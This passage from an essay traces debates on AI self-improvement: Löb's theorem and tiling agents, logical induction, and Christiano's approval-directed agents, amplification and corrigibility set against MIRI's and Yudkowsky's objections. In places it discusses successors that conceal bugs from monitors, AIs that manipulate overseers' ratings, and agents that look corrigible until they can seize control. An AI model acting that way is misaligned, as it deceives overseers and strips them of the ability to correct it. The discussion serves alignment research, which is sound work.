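If $P$ is "0 = 1", then $\Box P\to P$ means that $T$ never proves 0 = 1, i.e. that $T$ is consistent. Löb's theorem then implies that a theory of this kind can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The argument uses only a few general properties of provability, so similar problems arise outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they contain self-referential sentences, and proposes two logics that avoid this. The difficulty also remains for reasoners with limited memory and speed, because Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem that applies to them in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*.

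### Why the parent cannot approve an equal

Suppose an AI, the parent, has to keep a reactor from melting down, and it takes an action only after proving in a theory $T$ that the action keeps the reactor safe. It considers building a successor with faster hardware but the same theory and rule. The successor looks at least as safe as the parent, but the parent cannot prove that it is.

1. The parent can read the successor's program. It can therefore prove that if the successor takes some action $b$, there is a proof in $T$ that $b$ is safe.
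2. The parent doesn't know which action the successor will choose, so it has to establish for every possible $b$ that if $T$ proves $b$ safe, then $b$ is safe.
3. By Löb's theorem, $T$ establishes this for a particular $b$ only if it already proves that $b$ is safe. But some possible actions would melt the reactor, and no sound theory proves those safe.
4. The parent therefore lacks the general assurance it needs, and its own rule forbids it to build the successor.

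If the parent instead waits for the successor to propose each action and checks the proof itself, the parent is still making every decision and has delegated nothing. An AI with this rule has the same trouble approving its own continued operation. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), a response to MIRI's work, the mathematician Nik Weaver pointed out that the agent cannot even affirm that the reasoning it used before the change was sound.

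One way around this is to give the successor a weaker theory. Let $T_0$ be Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Let $T_1$ be $T_0$ plus, for every sentence $P$, the axiom "if $T_0$ proves $P$, then $P$". Let $T_2$ add the same axioms about $T_1$, and so on up to $T_n$. Each theory after $T_0$ justifies trusting proofs in the theory below it, but not its own proofs.

An AI that uses $T_3$ can approve a successor that uses $T_2$, because $T_3$ contains exactly the axioms needed for step 2 of the parent's reasoning. That successor can approve an AI that uses $T_1$, which can approve one that uses $T_0$. After these three rewrites, the last AI cannot approve another like itself. In general, a chain that starts from $T_n$ allows $n$ rewrites. The designers can make $n$ as large as they like, but they have to choose it at the start. Every successor can also prove less than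 its parent, even if it runs a thousand times faster.

### What MIRI concluded

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had described this difficulty, which they called the Löbian obstacle, in a 2013 paper on "tiling" agents, which are agents that approve successors like themselves. The paper also gave two ways around the weakening chain. According to Weaver's summary, both produce an endless sequence of agents in which each can use a proof to justify activating the next, and no agent's theory falls below a strength fixed at the start.

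These constructions did not settle the matter. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a later summary of MIRI's agenda, describes two opposite ways to fail. Agents that trust their future selves because they trust the output of their own reasoning are inconsistent, while agents that trust their future selves for no reason tend to be consistent but can put a task off forever. For example, suppose an agent must press a button at some point, on any day it likes. Each morning it trusts tomorrow's version of itself to make sure the button gets pressed, so it puts the task off and never presses the button. By 2019 the results still covered only limited kinds of agent, such as those that accept any outcome above a threshold instead of looking for the best one.

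In the abstract printed in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares called it unlikely that a real AI would work entirely by proof, but they considered proof the best formal model available of reasoning about a smarter agent in general terms. The usual model, expected utility maximisation, did not help because it does not account for a reasoner's inability to predict a smarter successor's actions in detail. They hoped that insights from the logical setting would carry over to more realistic ones. Their agenda also mentions that early attempts to combine logic with probability had met many of the same obstacles.

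Soares and Fallenstein conceded in a footnote to the agenda that an agent that reasoned perfectly under logical uncertainty would also reason well about building successors. They still wanted to examine successor-building separately, because human reasoning is fallible and the case is so important. Vingean reflection therefore seems more like an important check on a theory of reasoning than a separate missing piece.

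### What logical induction added

MIRI's logical induction algorithm has a form of self-trust. Each day, it revises its probabilities for the sentences of a formal language while a slow theorem-prover supplies proofs (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, *Logical Induction*, 2016).

Each probability is treated as the price of a share that pays one dollar if a sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50 per cent. The traders are all the programs that can work out their trades reasonably quickly (in polynomial time). A reasoner is a logical inductor if none of these traders can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount. Suppose the prices of a sentence and its negation add up to 80 cents. A trader can buy both and is sure to collect a dollar, whatever the sentence means. A reasoner that kept making this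 mistake would lose money without limit, so a logical inductor has to stop making it. The algorithm combines more and more traders into one large trader, and each day it looks for prices at which that trader has almost nothing to gain.

Many useful properties follow from this requirement. If nobody has a quick way to predict distant digits of $\pi$, a logical inductor comes to give each possible digit a probability of about 10 per cent. It also comes to trust arithmetic in a limited way. For any computable function $f$, however fast it grows, and for large $n$, a logical inductor is nearly certain by day $n$ that no proof of a contradiction from Peano arithmetic has $f(n)$ symbols or fewer. But it never becomes certain that there is no such proof of any length.

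The self-trust theorem says, very roughly, that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{now}}\big(\phi \mid \mathbb{P}_{\text{later}}(\phi)>p\big)\gtrsim p.$$

Suppose a logical inductor now assigns a low probability to a sentence $\phi$. Conditional on its later self being more than 95 per cent confident of $\phi$, it still assigns $\phi$ a probability of at least about 95 per cent. This is close to the trust that the parent AI required but could not have. Löb's theorem does not rule out the inductor's trust because that trust concerns probabilities that become accurate over time, whereas the parent needed a proof.

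But an AI could not use the theorem alone to decide whether to build a successor. The theorem concerns one algorithm's trust in the beliefs it will hold after more thinking. A successor might run a different program, and might have different goals, which the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem also holds only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues described the algorithm's running time as "abysmal" and wrote that its convergence bounds are uncomputable, so there is no general way to calculate when the probabilities have become good enough. An AI about to make an irreversible change needs to know whether they are good enough at that moment. A logical inductor also makes no decisions. Comparing "build the successor" with "don't build it" means reasoning about an action the agent will not take, and the 2016 paper has no guarantees for that.

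Work on agents that make decisions came later. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, recalled that Stuart Armstrong had observed in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would keep their properties from one version to the next. Demski and colleagues sketched basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility, about twelve years after the tiling paper. MIRI could argue from this slow progress that the work needed an early start. A critic could reply that Armstrong had identified how to avoid the obstacle almost immediately, and that it mattered mainly for agents nobody was going to build.

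### One more quantity to estimate

Christiano, in *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, took roughly the critic's view in 2014, before logical induction existed. He asked the reader to imagine an agent A that shares our values and can estimate any particular quantity as well as we can. Let $U$ measure how good an outcome is by those values. A is considering a future that contains another agent, B, which might be a new design or a later version of A. To decide whether to create B, A has to estimate

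$$\mathbb{E}[\,U \mid \text{B exists}\,].$$

A can estimate this quantity like any other. If A estimates as well as people do, people won't be able to predict whether its estimate is too high or too low. If B also pursues $U$, A will understand that B's existence tends to be good. A doesn't need a proof that B is safe, or a special axiom that agents like itself can be trusted.

Christiano concluded that researchers would probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, since a system that couldn't make such estimates would not be at human level. If they didn't, they could probably leave it safely to a human-level AI. He accepted that reasoning under logical uncertainty raises open philosophical questions, some of which arise when reasoning about oneself. But he didn't think self-improvement was an especially important safety problem, and preferred to work on others.

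Christiano's argument and the footnote in MIRI's agenda have nearly the same premise, that an agent good at reasoning in general will also be good at reasoning about successors. Soares and Fallenstein then asked how anyone could be confident that the agent's reasoning was good enough. Christiano included good reasoning in his description of A, so his argument depends largely on whether the first human-level systems fit that description.

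### Ten changes or a billion

An AI that rewrites itself many times may need extreme confidence in each rewrite. To keep the total risk of disaster at about 1 per cent over a billion rewrites, it could allow each one a risk of only about one in 100 billion. Ordinary testing can't provide that much assurance, but formal proof might. With only ten rewrites, each could carry a risk of about one in a thousand for the same total risk.

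Christiano thought ten was much closer to the right number. Before AI does most of the work of designing AI, he argued, a bug in a new version is not catastrophic. Once AI does most of that work, a few improvements are enough to make everything people did earlier obsolete. He took a 30 per cent gain in efficiency to be fairly small for a significant change to a piece of software. Ten of them give

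$$1.3^{10}\approx 13.8,$$

which is more than a thirteenfold improvement. By then, much more capable systems would be checking the next change. In his view, people should at the most extreme be talking about tens of changes.

An AI might make thousands of tiny changes, but Christiano pointed out that it could save them up and release them together. If it waits until it has a 30 per cent gain, it never works below $1/1.3$, or about 77 per cent, of the speed it could have had. He also thought that the failures of many related small changes would tend to occur together, so their risks do not simply add up.

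If ten rewrites are enough, even the weakening chain of theories is long enough, because designers who started with $T_{100}$ would have a hundred approved rewrites. This suggests that running out of theories was never a serious practical danger, though it would not have satisfied Fallenstein and Soares, who wanted an understanding that would carry over to agents that don't use proofs.

The thirteenfold figure is less reassuring about values than about skill. Ten improvements make the original engineering obsolete, but the original goals still matter because each version passes its goals on to the next. If the third version has slightly different values, the more capable versions after it will have no reason to change them back. The small number of changes makes it easier to check each one thoroughly, but a missed error would be just as permanent.

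Christiano therefore also had to argue that the AI would catch the errors that matter. He worried most about self-concealing bugs, which presumably stay hidden because the new system has a motive to hide them. Such a bug has to subtly change what the program pursues while leaving its behavior almost exactly as intended, and he thought a bug that specific was probably much easier to avoid than bugs in general. Earlier versions could monitor their successors, and several separate monitoring systems would be unlikely to fail in the same unexpected situation. Even a decision to deceive presumably comes from a calculation the monitors could observe.

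Christiano also used the example of a memory-overwriting flaw, which Soares later used too. Such a flaw normally makes a program crash or produce nonsense. It rewrites the program in a subtle and harmful way only if an attacker has arranged it, and Christiano saw no such attacker in AI design. He added that designers can choose kinds of AI in which any small mistake produces something broken or obviously malicious rather than a competent deceiver.

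The claim that there is no attacker seems to me the weakest of these points, because a search for better designs can have the same effect as an attacker without anyone intending it. If designers produce a huge number of candidates and keep those that pass a test, some will pass because of flaws in the test. Christiano's agent could allow for this in its estimates, but it would have to know how the search produced the candidates and how its own tests were likely to fail.

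If A found that it could not reach the confidence it needed, it would hold back. The danger is that careless competitors would then go ahead, so doing the work early might save the careful side some time. Christiano accepted this, but replied that a human-level AI would also be as good as humans at building reliable systems and judging their reliability. The remaining question was how much it helps to do the work now instead of when people need it. He guessed that it doesn't help very much, and thought nobody had yet made a strong case that it does.

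### Could a mistake about reasoning become permanent?

Another worry is that the designers leave something out of the AI's standards of reasoning. Suppose the first AI rejects a pattern of argument that people accept, then designs successors that reject it too, and nobody ever corrects the mistake. The result might be a system that reasons well about everything except its own behaviour. The MIRI agenda raises a related concern about delegation. People who understand ideal Bayesian inference could ask an AI to find better approximations to it. But people with no theory of probability would have trouble even asking for "good ways to revise how confident you are about claims", and would not know whether they had got what they wanted.

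Christiano answered that an AI trying to make correct predictions will tend to adopt whatever patterns of reasoning produce them. It can learn to rely on arithmetic the same way it learns to rely on a law of nature. He doubted that people are built to accept certain rules of logic, since they have long argued about those rules and developed them to fit the facts. Even if human brains are wired for logic, natural selection produced them without reasoning logically. People trust themselves, when they do, because they have seen that they are often right, not because they have an axiom of self-trust.

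Christiano's argument is persuasive for judgements where an AI finds out whether it was right. A system that rejected arithmetic, for example, would soon make bad predictions. The argument is less persuasive for judgements whose results come late or never, such as whether a much smarter successor will still share the AI's goals decades from now. An AI could have a poor standard for that judgement and still predict nearly everything else well. Some lessons from ordinary cases would presumably transfer, as they do for people, but his argument doesn't show that enough of them would.

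Christiano had a more specific reply to the paradoxes. Let X be the sentence "I assign this sentence less than 50 per cent probability", and suppose I learn that I assign it 49 per cent. Then X is true, so I change my mind and start believing it. This did not alarm Christiano, who thought an agent should treat its own judgements much as it treats those of wise peers, as evidence that may be strong but that new information can overturn. Here the new information is the exact probability the agent had assigned.

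Logical induction later gave a precise account of sentences that refer to their own probability. Take the sentence "on day $n$ this sentence will have a probability below 50 per cent", and treat its probability as the price of a share that pays a dollar if the sentence is true. If the price on day $n$ is clearly below 50 cents, traders see that the sentence will be true and buy; if it is clearly above, they sell. The price therefore settles so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on. Garrabrant and colleagues compared this to a friend with a precise brain scanner asking how likely you think it is that, at ten o'clock tomorrow, you will give this same claim less than a certain probability.

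The self-trust theorem also allows the exception Christiano wanted. Take a sentence which says that the logical inductor's later probability for it will be below 50 per cent. If the inductor learns that this probability will be exactly 50 per cent, it concludes that the sentence is almost certainly false. If it learns only that the probability will be extremely close to 50 per cent, it answers roughly 50 per cent. So it usually defers to its later self, but can overrule it when knowing the exact probability reveals the answer. This matches Christiano's informal view. But MIRI's researchers found the mathematics, and Christiano had not explained how an agent should come to trust a source in the first place. He said that question was worth answering but needed different techniques from MIRI's work on approving successors.

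### When A is not the agent Christiano described

Christiano's argument depends on A sharing our values and making estimates as good as ours. Suppose first that A estimates well but has the wrong values and pursues some other goal $V$. The argument still works with $V$ in place of $U$, because A will judge accurately which successors promote $V$ and build those. A perfect theory of self-trust would only make it better at passing on the wrong goal. This kind of failure is therefore a reason to work on the first system's values, not to prioritize Vingean reflection. Christiano wanted to focus on those values, for example by training AI on human approval.

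An AI with the wrong values might hesitate to improve itself. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) argues that such an AI has much the same reason to fear a more capable successor as people have to fear a more capable AI, because the successor might not share its goals. Salib allows that some AIs might fail to notice this risk, and that others might solve the alignment problem and improve themselves safely. That improvement would be safe for the AI but not for people, who would face a more capable system with the same wrong goal once the AI knew how to make a successor loyal to $V$. The AI's caution would therefore give people more time but no lasting protection.

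Now suppose that A shares our values but estimates badly. It could then approve a harmful successor by mistake, a failure that a theory of reasoning might help with. Good calibration on average would not rule out such a mistake. If an AI makes a thousand judgements with 99 per cent confidence and gets 990 of them right, it is perfectly calibrated, but the ten mistakes might all be about its successors. Christiano excluded this case by assuming that A's estimate of any particular quantity is as good as ours. This is a strong assumption, because an AI could equal people in mathematics and programming well before it equals them in judging what another AI will do.

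*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests why an AI might be bad at judging its own successors. It argues that systems which improve themselves by trial and error stall because their self-models are too coarse to predict their own behaviour, and that they would need an accurate account of how they process information, make errors and respond to being changed. Because of the Löbian obstacle, the paper abandons exact self-verification and aims for approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. That is close to Christiano's approach, but it leaves open what the successor does after the period ends.

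In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved that no automatic test for deciding which changes to accept can always finish, accept every real improvement and reject everything else. The proof builds a candidate program that runs the test on itself, then behaves badly if the test accepts it and well if the test rejects it. Tests that use random choices fail too, even if they are allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time. If the designers limit how many candidates they consider and how long they run each one, an exhaustive check can reliably find improvements in the measured score. But Moser and colleagues also constructed a series of accepted changes that each raise the measured score and lower the true score.

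These worst cases don't refute Christiano, who never asked for a perfect test. His agent estimates the true value $U$, and if it is well calibrated, it will notice when a measured score is no longer a good guide. The falling series shows what could happen to an agent that doesn't notice. The decline could happen within ten changes, so making few changes doesn't protect against a bad measure.

Even if A is everything Christiano assumed, it may be unable to tell whether a much smarter agent is safe. He set the standard at human ability, and people may be unable to tell either. Since A shares their values, it would recognise the risk and wait, or look for a better way to judge. The danger would then be the one Soares described, in which the people on a careful project know what is wrong but cannot fix it before a careless project overtakes them. A theory developed in advance might shorten the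 delay. So might many human-level AIs working on the problem with an actual design to study, which the researchers of 2014 did not have.

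## How was an aligned AI supposed to take over the unfinished work?

Christiano hoped to start with an AI weak enough for people to supervise, use it to help supervise a slightly stronger one, and so on. At every stage the overseer would be a little more capable than the system in training, which was supposed to keep that system aligned. If this worked, people would eventually have AI systems at least as good at research as they were, and could hand over the work on decision theory, logical uncertainty and the rest of MIRI's list. Christiano developed the idea in about forty short essays on a blog about what he called AI control. He changed his mind on several points, so no single essay contains the whole programme.

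### Doing what an overseer would approve

Christiano's basic example has a person called Hugh and an AI called Arthur. Arthur predicts how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the one with the highest predicted rating. Christiano called this approval-directed behaviour. In chess, a goal-directed program plays the moves it expects to win with, whereas Arthur plays the moves Hugh would think are good. It passes over a brilliant sacrifice if Hugh would never see the point of it, so it plays only as well as the weaker of the two.

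In return, mistakes should do less damage. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur becomes a careless assistant, and Hugh will probably notice. An agent with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has a reason to hide the error from its designers and resist correction. The designers also commit to very little, since Arthur can replace its way of reasoning, its decision procedure or even its overseer whenever Hugh would approve.

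Hugh's ratings do have to reflect how much is at stake. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, Arthur expects a rating of 0.99 for driving across and 0.01 for taking a detour, so it drives across. If Hugh instead gave an unnecessary detour 0.995, and still gave 0 to driving onto a bridge that collapses, Arthur would expect just over 0.995 for the detour and would take it.

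A more serious problem is that Arthur might find actions that fool Hugh. One reader imagined a computer that simulates Hugh's reaction to a description of every possible action and picks the one he likes most. It would pick the action whose description brainwashed him most effectively. Christiano replied that the overseer should be smarter than the process that comes up with the actions. He also wanted approval to govern Arthur's thinking. Arthur would perform a calculation because Hugh would approve of it, and Hugh would not approve of a search for flaws in his own ratings. This answer is reasonable in principle, but it requires a very capable overseer who can tell what Arthur is thinking.

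Approval-directed agents are one kind of what Christiano called act-based agents. Other kinds imitate the user or work out what the user wants done next. All of them serve narrow preferences. A chess player may want to castle, keep a bishop, win the game, earn respect for a research team and live a fulfilling life. An act-based agent concentrates on the wishes near the start of that list. Christiano admitted that he could not say exactly what made a preference narrow. A narrow preference can still be well considered. In one reader's illustration, a Go or chess program's neural network produces a move immediately, and a long search may then change the choice. Both preferences are about the next move, but the second has more thought behind it.

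Narrow preferences matter to the dispute with MIRI because several of MIRI's problems come from trying to specify what the whole future should be like. A person who wants help with today's work doesn't have to define diamond in terms of fundamental physics. Taylor thought an AI with narrow aims ought to avoid both that problem and decision theory, since people may not have a decision theory yet. As she understood it, MIRI was wary because the idea was vague and the old confusions might come back once somebody made it precise. She proposed to test this with toy models of agents with narrow values and no overall utility function, and she would not have been very surprised if the models turned out to be a mess.

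### One round of training

Act-based agents have only as much foresight as the people they serve. Christiano's essay *Approval-directed bootstrapping* suggests getting around this limit by having a weak agent think for a long time so that it can oversee a slightly smarter one. In the comments on Dewey's post, Christiano wrote that a person can spend roughly an hour on a task and train an AI to do it in milliseconds, and that an aligned AI can then train its successor the same way.

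Suppose the task is to judge research plans, and "milliseconds" means ten of them. One round would go like this:

1. A person spends an hour on each of many plans. A learning system trains on the results until it can judge a plan about as well as the person does, in ten milliseconds.
2. The person takes on a harder problem, divides it into a thousand smaller ones and gives these to copies of the system. Even one after another, the copies finish in ten seconds. They have done about a thousand hours' worth of human work, and the person still has nearly the whole hour to choose the questions and put the answers together.
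3. The person and the copies form a team that is slow and expensive but more capable than the person alone. Christiano called this step capability amplification.
4. A new system trains to do in milliseconds what the team does in an hour. This step is called distillation.
5. The person swaps the old copies for copies of the new system and starts again.

If $H$ is the person and $A_n$ is the system after $n$ rounds, then

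$$A_{n+1}=\text{Distill}\big(\text{Amplify}(H,A_n)\big).$$

A person and several copies of the current AI work as a team to train the next one. The new AI should be better than the current one but worse than the team, so the team can check its work. As the AIs improve, the person contributes less and less, until the team is essentially several copies of the current AI working together.

AlphaGo Zero, a version of DeepMind's Go program that learned without human games, improved in a similar way. Its network suggested moves, a search using the network found better ones, and DeepMind then trained the network to suggest those directly. Christiano pointed out that this works only because the search would play perfect Go if it had unlimited time. Amplification would likewise need a way of combining copies that gives better and better answers as their number grows.

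The approach also requires that people can break hard thinking into easier pieces. This is easier in Go, where a player can examine each continuation separately, than in translation, where a fluent speaker often can't explain why a phrase sounds right. Christiano suggested that at some point the system may have to rely on a statistical regularity without breaking it down further, in which case the overseer couldn't inspect that part of its reasoning.

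In distillation, the team trains the new system by imitation, but also rewards it for good work, questions it about its reasons, and looks for situations in which it behaves badly. Detailed checks take a long time, but the team can limit them to a few decisions chosen at random. If it spends a day examining one decision in every million, and each decision takes a second, the checking adds less than a tenth of a second per decision on average. The system would have to be ready to justify any decision, much as a company has to be ready for an auditor. Christiano called the task of working out the reasons behind a decision "informed oversight", and he had no guarantee that a system's explanations would match its actual reasoning.

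Christiano's programme became less straightforward as he worked on it. In March 2016 he considered one of its problems the most serious, but by the end of the year he had added a note that it no longer was. Dai pointed out that this was because other problems now looked harder. Christiano had written that it was "not at all clear" that sufficiently robust learning was possible, and that the method for breaking up tasks was further from existing practice than any other part of the programme.

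### Why decision theory could wait

The usual way to describe a good choice is to say that an AI should take the action $a$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[\,U(w)\mid do(a)\,],$$

where $U(w)$ is how good people would judge the world $w$ to be after an ideal process of reflection. The trouble is in $do(a)$, the supposition that the agent takes action $a$, because this is where puzzles such as the prisoner's dilemma against a copy arise.

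*Indirect decision theory* proposes to replace $U$ with a function $U'(a)$, the value people would assign to the *action* $a$ after the same reflection. The AI then takes the action with the highest expected $U'$. The designers don't have to define $do(a)$, because whatever definition people would eventually settle on is part of the judgement the AI is trying to predict. In the meantime, if the AI is uncertain whether people would endorse cooperating with a copy, for example, it can weigh both possibilities or ask.

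Christiano conceded that this feels like cheating. The AI still has to be good at working out what its actions will lead to, and no redefinition can supply that skill. But the designers avoid committing permanently to one philosophical answer. He thought the imagined reflection only had to be as wise as the AI, since a consequence that the AI can't anticipate won't affect its choice.

He thought the best reason to study decision theory early was that the most effective AI systems may be built internally around maximising expected utility over possible worlds, and judging actions directly may not be an adequate substitute. Understanding decision theory might then help people see how a system's overall behaviour arises from its parts. He found this case "weaker and more subtle than is often assumed", and was not yet convinced that people couldn't delegate the subject to AI.

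Soares had another objection, which Taylor passed on in a separate discussion. To predict what Hugh would say about a complicated plan, Arthur has to do a good deal of planning itself, at least to decide which calculations are worth doing. A learning system might acquire this ability without anyone understanding it, and the predictor would then contain the unexplained reasoning that MIRI worried about. In the failure Taylor described, a system becomes very good at planning but remains mediocre at working out people's goals. It then predicts people well in training and occasionally produces an excellent plan for the wrong goal. She was not fully convinced by the argument, and another participant doubted that predicting planners requires a theory of planning, any more than a weather predictor has to be designed around meteorology.

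Christiano agreed with most of the premises. He expected capable systems to contain something like goal-directed reasoning that people might not understand. But he thought a faulty decision theory was a "really mild failure mode", and that a system unable to cope with one could never cope with a hostile component. Many decision theories are the best choice by their own standards, so an agent that starts with a bad one and doesn't defer to anyone may keep it forever. An agent that defers to people can use a bad one for a while and let them replace it later. This is a strong reply as long as the agent keeps deferring and nothing irreversible happens before the theory is replaced.

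Researchers would then work on the theory under better conditions. In one hopeful scenario, two countries racing to build AI both use Christiano's methods. Their systems stay under control and help negotiate a treaty, and during the peace that follows, researchers solve the problems on MIRI's agenda properly. In a grimmer scenario, one country wins a war and sets up a world government, but people are still in charge and can do the research.

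### How accurate does the AI have to be?

All of this assumes that the first systems understand their overseers well enough. Christiano thought an AI would need only a vague idea of people to guess that they would not approve of being killed, would not do it themselves and would not want it done as a step toward something else. He pictured the correct interpretation of a person's wishes as a point inside a huge crater of acceptable ones. He expected an AI that landed anywhere in the crater to ask what to do and avoid manipulating anyone, which would bring it closer to the centre over time.

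Yudkowsky objected that a learning system might form a general theory of its user, perhaps that the user approves of whatever maximises expected utility, and get the details slightly wrong. The best action under that theory could kill the user. Christiano called this a comically bad prediction of what a person would approve, and did not believe that only another human could see how bad it was. Ryan Carey, a commenter, argued that being nearly right is probably fine if an AI chooses among the kinds of things people normally do, but that an AI searching hard for the highest-scoring action is likely to find a strange one whose score is wrong. Christiano's argument therefore depends on both a good model of people and a limit on how the AI searches.

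In June 2017, Christiano gave a related argument in *Corrigibility*. He used the word for a broad disposition to help people notice and correct mistakes, stay informed, clarify what they want and remain in control of their resources, though it often refers to something more specific, such as letting people press an off switch. An act-based agent turns off when its user presses the button because the user wants it to, so it needs no special mechanism for this. He contrasted this with an agent that accepts correction only because doing so currently serves its own long-term values. If those values differ even slightly from the user's, the two may become adversaries.

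The main claim is that a corrigible agent wants its successors to share Hugh's preferences, whereas an ordinary agent passes on its own, distortions included. The corrigible agent may have only a rough idea of Hugh's preferences, but it knows that he would like that idea to improve. Christiano compared the ordinary agent's situation to walking along a balance beam and the corrigible agent's to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small step to the side does no lasting harm.

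He needed this argument because amplification goes through many rounds. One commenter on Dewey's post, apparently Krueger, suspected that errors would compound. If every round had an independent 1 per cent chance of introducing a permanent error, a hundred rounds would avoid one only about 37 per cent of the time. Christiano answered that most errors would not be permanent, because a team of AIs whose values had drifted a little would still try to find and correct the drift. Designers could then concentrate on the distinct failures that destroy corrigibility.

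But Christiano acknowledged that the argument does not show that such failures are rare. He allowed that some small changes to a mind would make it stop being corrigible, and that designers have to choose a kind of system that would remain corrigible despite its likely errors. His claim that corrigibility is easy to learn applies mainly to situations like those in training. He wrote that learned corrigibility does not adequately protect against failures of the learning itself. An agent that behaves well only until it sees a chance to seize control was never corrigible, even though it looks corrigible until then.

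### Would solving MIRI's problem solve Christiano's?

In July 2017 Dai questioned whether Dewey should cite Christiano's approach as more promising than HRAD. He thought MIRI's approach had received at least ten times as much public discussion, so Christiano's might look better only because fewer people had looked for its faults. Christiano agreed with the basic point but replied that his proposals were much more concrete. He was already writing pseudocode and code that people could criticise.

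Christiano also argued that MIRI would eventually face the same problems as his own approach. Solomonoff induction and logical inductors can fail unpredictably for much the same reasons as trained neural networks. MIRI would have to break thinking into smaller steps, as amplification does. Both programmes also rely on some account of what people would want after careful reflection, although MIRI's was vague enough to have avoided detailed criticism. Christiano thought that if the two programmes shared these difficulties, researchers should work on them before decision theory or self-reference.

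He made a stronger claim about the second of these problems, saying that a solution to agent foundations would definitely solve capability amplification, but not the other way round. MIRI wanted to describe intelligence in steps simple enough for a transistor, such as a single logical deduction or a small change to a probability. Amplification needs only steps that a person can carry out. Since people can do anything a transistor can, and much more, a breakdown that works for transistors should also work for people. MIRI's task is harder, but its designers fix every step in advance, which gives them more reason to trust the result.

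Dai did not see how MIRI's solution would help him if he were the person in the middle of the team. It might require him to search through all possible actions using his utility function to measure success, and he would have no utility function to use. The two problems also seemed very different to him. MIRI was trying to design an agent that could safely use any amount of computing power and improve its own code, while amplification tries to organise copies of short-lived people who don't know their own values.

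The disagreement depends largely on what counts as a solution. Dai accepted that a complete design for a friendly AI would be enough, apart from some doubts about efficiency, because the people in the team could carry out its program by hand. But such a design already includes the right goal, which HRAD by itself does not. Christiano's reduction is therefore convincing for MIRI's whole project but doubtful for the part Dewey was assessing.

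They also disagreed about how to handle the shared reliability problem. Christiano expected the same remedies to help both sides, such as inspecting learned hypotheses, training on deliberately difficult cases, or requiring several systems to agree. Dai took the faults of Solomonoff induction as a sign that it was the wrong ideal. He wanted to replace it rather than add safeguards to it, as he had replaced causal decision theory with his own updateless decision theory.

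Christiano put the chance that his overall approach could possibly work at "something like 50-50". As far as he could tell, MIRI's view was "obviously not". He thought people should try the easy approaches extensively before rallying behind an extremely hard one. He also thought MIRI believed it had already ruled out the easy ones for complicated reasons. Rob Bensinger of MIRI thought this was nearly right, but said MIRI did not regard Christiano's approach as the easy one. He suggested that an ordinary game theorist would find an agent with a utility function much less strange than a chain of AIs training each other.

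### Yudkowsky's criticism

Yudkowsky set out his objections at length in 2018. His main one was that training a system to do X produces a system that mostly does X but has "weird squiggles", where an input looks ordinary and the system's response is badly wrong. His evidence was adversarial examples, such as pictures altered very slightly so that an image classifier mislabels them. He did not think any realistic amount of extra computing power would remove the squiggles. He also argued that a system searching for powerful plans would keep encountering them because it would keep generating unusual inputs.

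He thought repeating the process would not help, because the first system must already be good enough at alignment to train a better successor than ordinary methods could. He thought a person with an IQ of 100 could not build an aligned mind with an IQ of 140 even in a thousand years. The first system would therefore have to be very capable, and so dangerous, when it had been shaped only by crude training that left irregularities in the result. He was generally suspicious of reaching a distant goal by an elaborate chain of small steps, such as trying to make an aeroplane by breeding birds and tying them together into larger and larger platforms instead of learning aerodynamics.

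Yudkowsky had a separate objection to learned deference. He thought a superintelligence could believe that 51 is a prime number (it is 3 times 17), and keep believing it however much it learned, while remaining competent at everything else. But he thought training would hardly ever produce such a mind, because nearly everything else it knew would count against the false belief. He considered an AI's lasting deference to people whose values differed from its own similarly unnatural.

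Yudkowsky also didn't think an overseer could check reasoning one step at a time. He argued that someone who can talk intelligently about Go but can't learn from playing it is missing part of what makes people intelligent, and that this part doesn't appear in anything they say. If designers knew how to recognise safe and intelligent steps of that kind, he argued, they could use that knowledge to build an aligned AI directly.

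Christiano agreed that any safe method of amplification could probably also be used to build a safe AI without the chain of training, though that AI would need a very large amount of computation. He called this a great reason to think amplification would be hard. He guessed that the difficulty of amplification accounted for about half of his disagreement with Yudkowsky, and that the other half was about whether anything like ordinary training could rule out the worst failures.

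He thought Yudkowsky had set the wrong standard there. The trained system had to avoid failures that nobody could recover from, but it did not have to match human judgement in every detail. It could avoid those failures by staying well clear of anything irreversible. Developers would train it on the strange inputs it actually generated and keep training as those inputs changed, so he was not relying on deference learned in one situation to last without further training in a very different one.

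He wanted the amplified team to find dangerous failures by searching for inputs that would make the new system misbehave. If the team misses a real fault in one search out of ten, and the searches are independent, ten searches will all miss it only once in ten billion cases. A tester that is good on average could therefore provide much stronger assurance about the system it tests.

The argument is weakest in assuming that repeated tests fail independently. Dai observed that a tester might do well on every system except the one that matters, in which case repeating the test would not help. Christiano answered that the tester would be trained repeatedly on that very system, so if it kept failing, it would not be performing well even on average. This answer works only if the tester can learn to find the fault. Christiano agreed that his approach could not succeed if such training was impossible.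 Yudkowsky had not shown that it was impossible, but in 2018 Christiano had not demonstrated that it could be done, and he described the argument as a direction for research.

### The theory Christiano did want

Taylor found one theoretical question that both sides wanted to answer. She called a task a learning problem if people could score an answer to it with less than about two weeks' work, and training is well suited to such problems. The question was how an aligned AI could safely learn simple rules of reasoning that also work on tasks where people can't score an answer that quickly, or at all.

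Approval alone may not be enough, because the overseer may not know which rules to approve. Christiano favoured theoretical work on this question in the style of agent foundations, though his version would have been quite different from MIRI's agenda.

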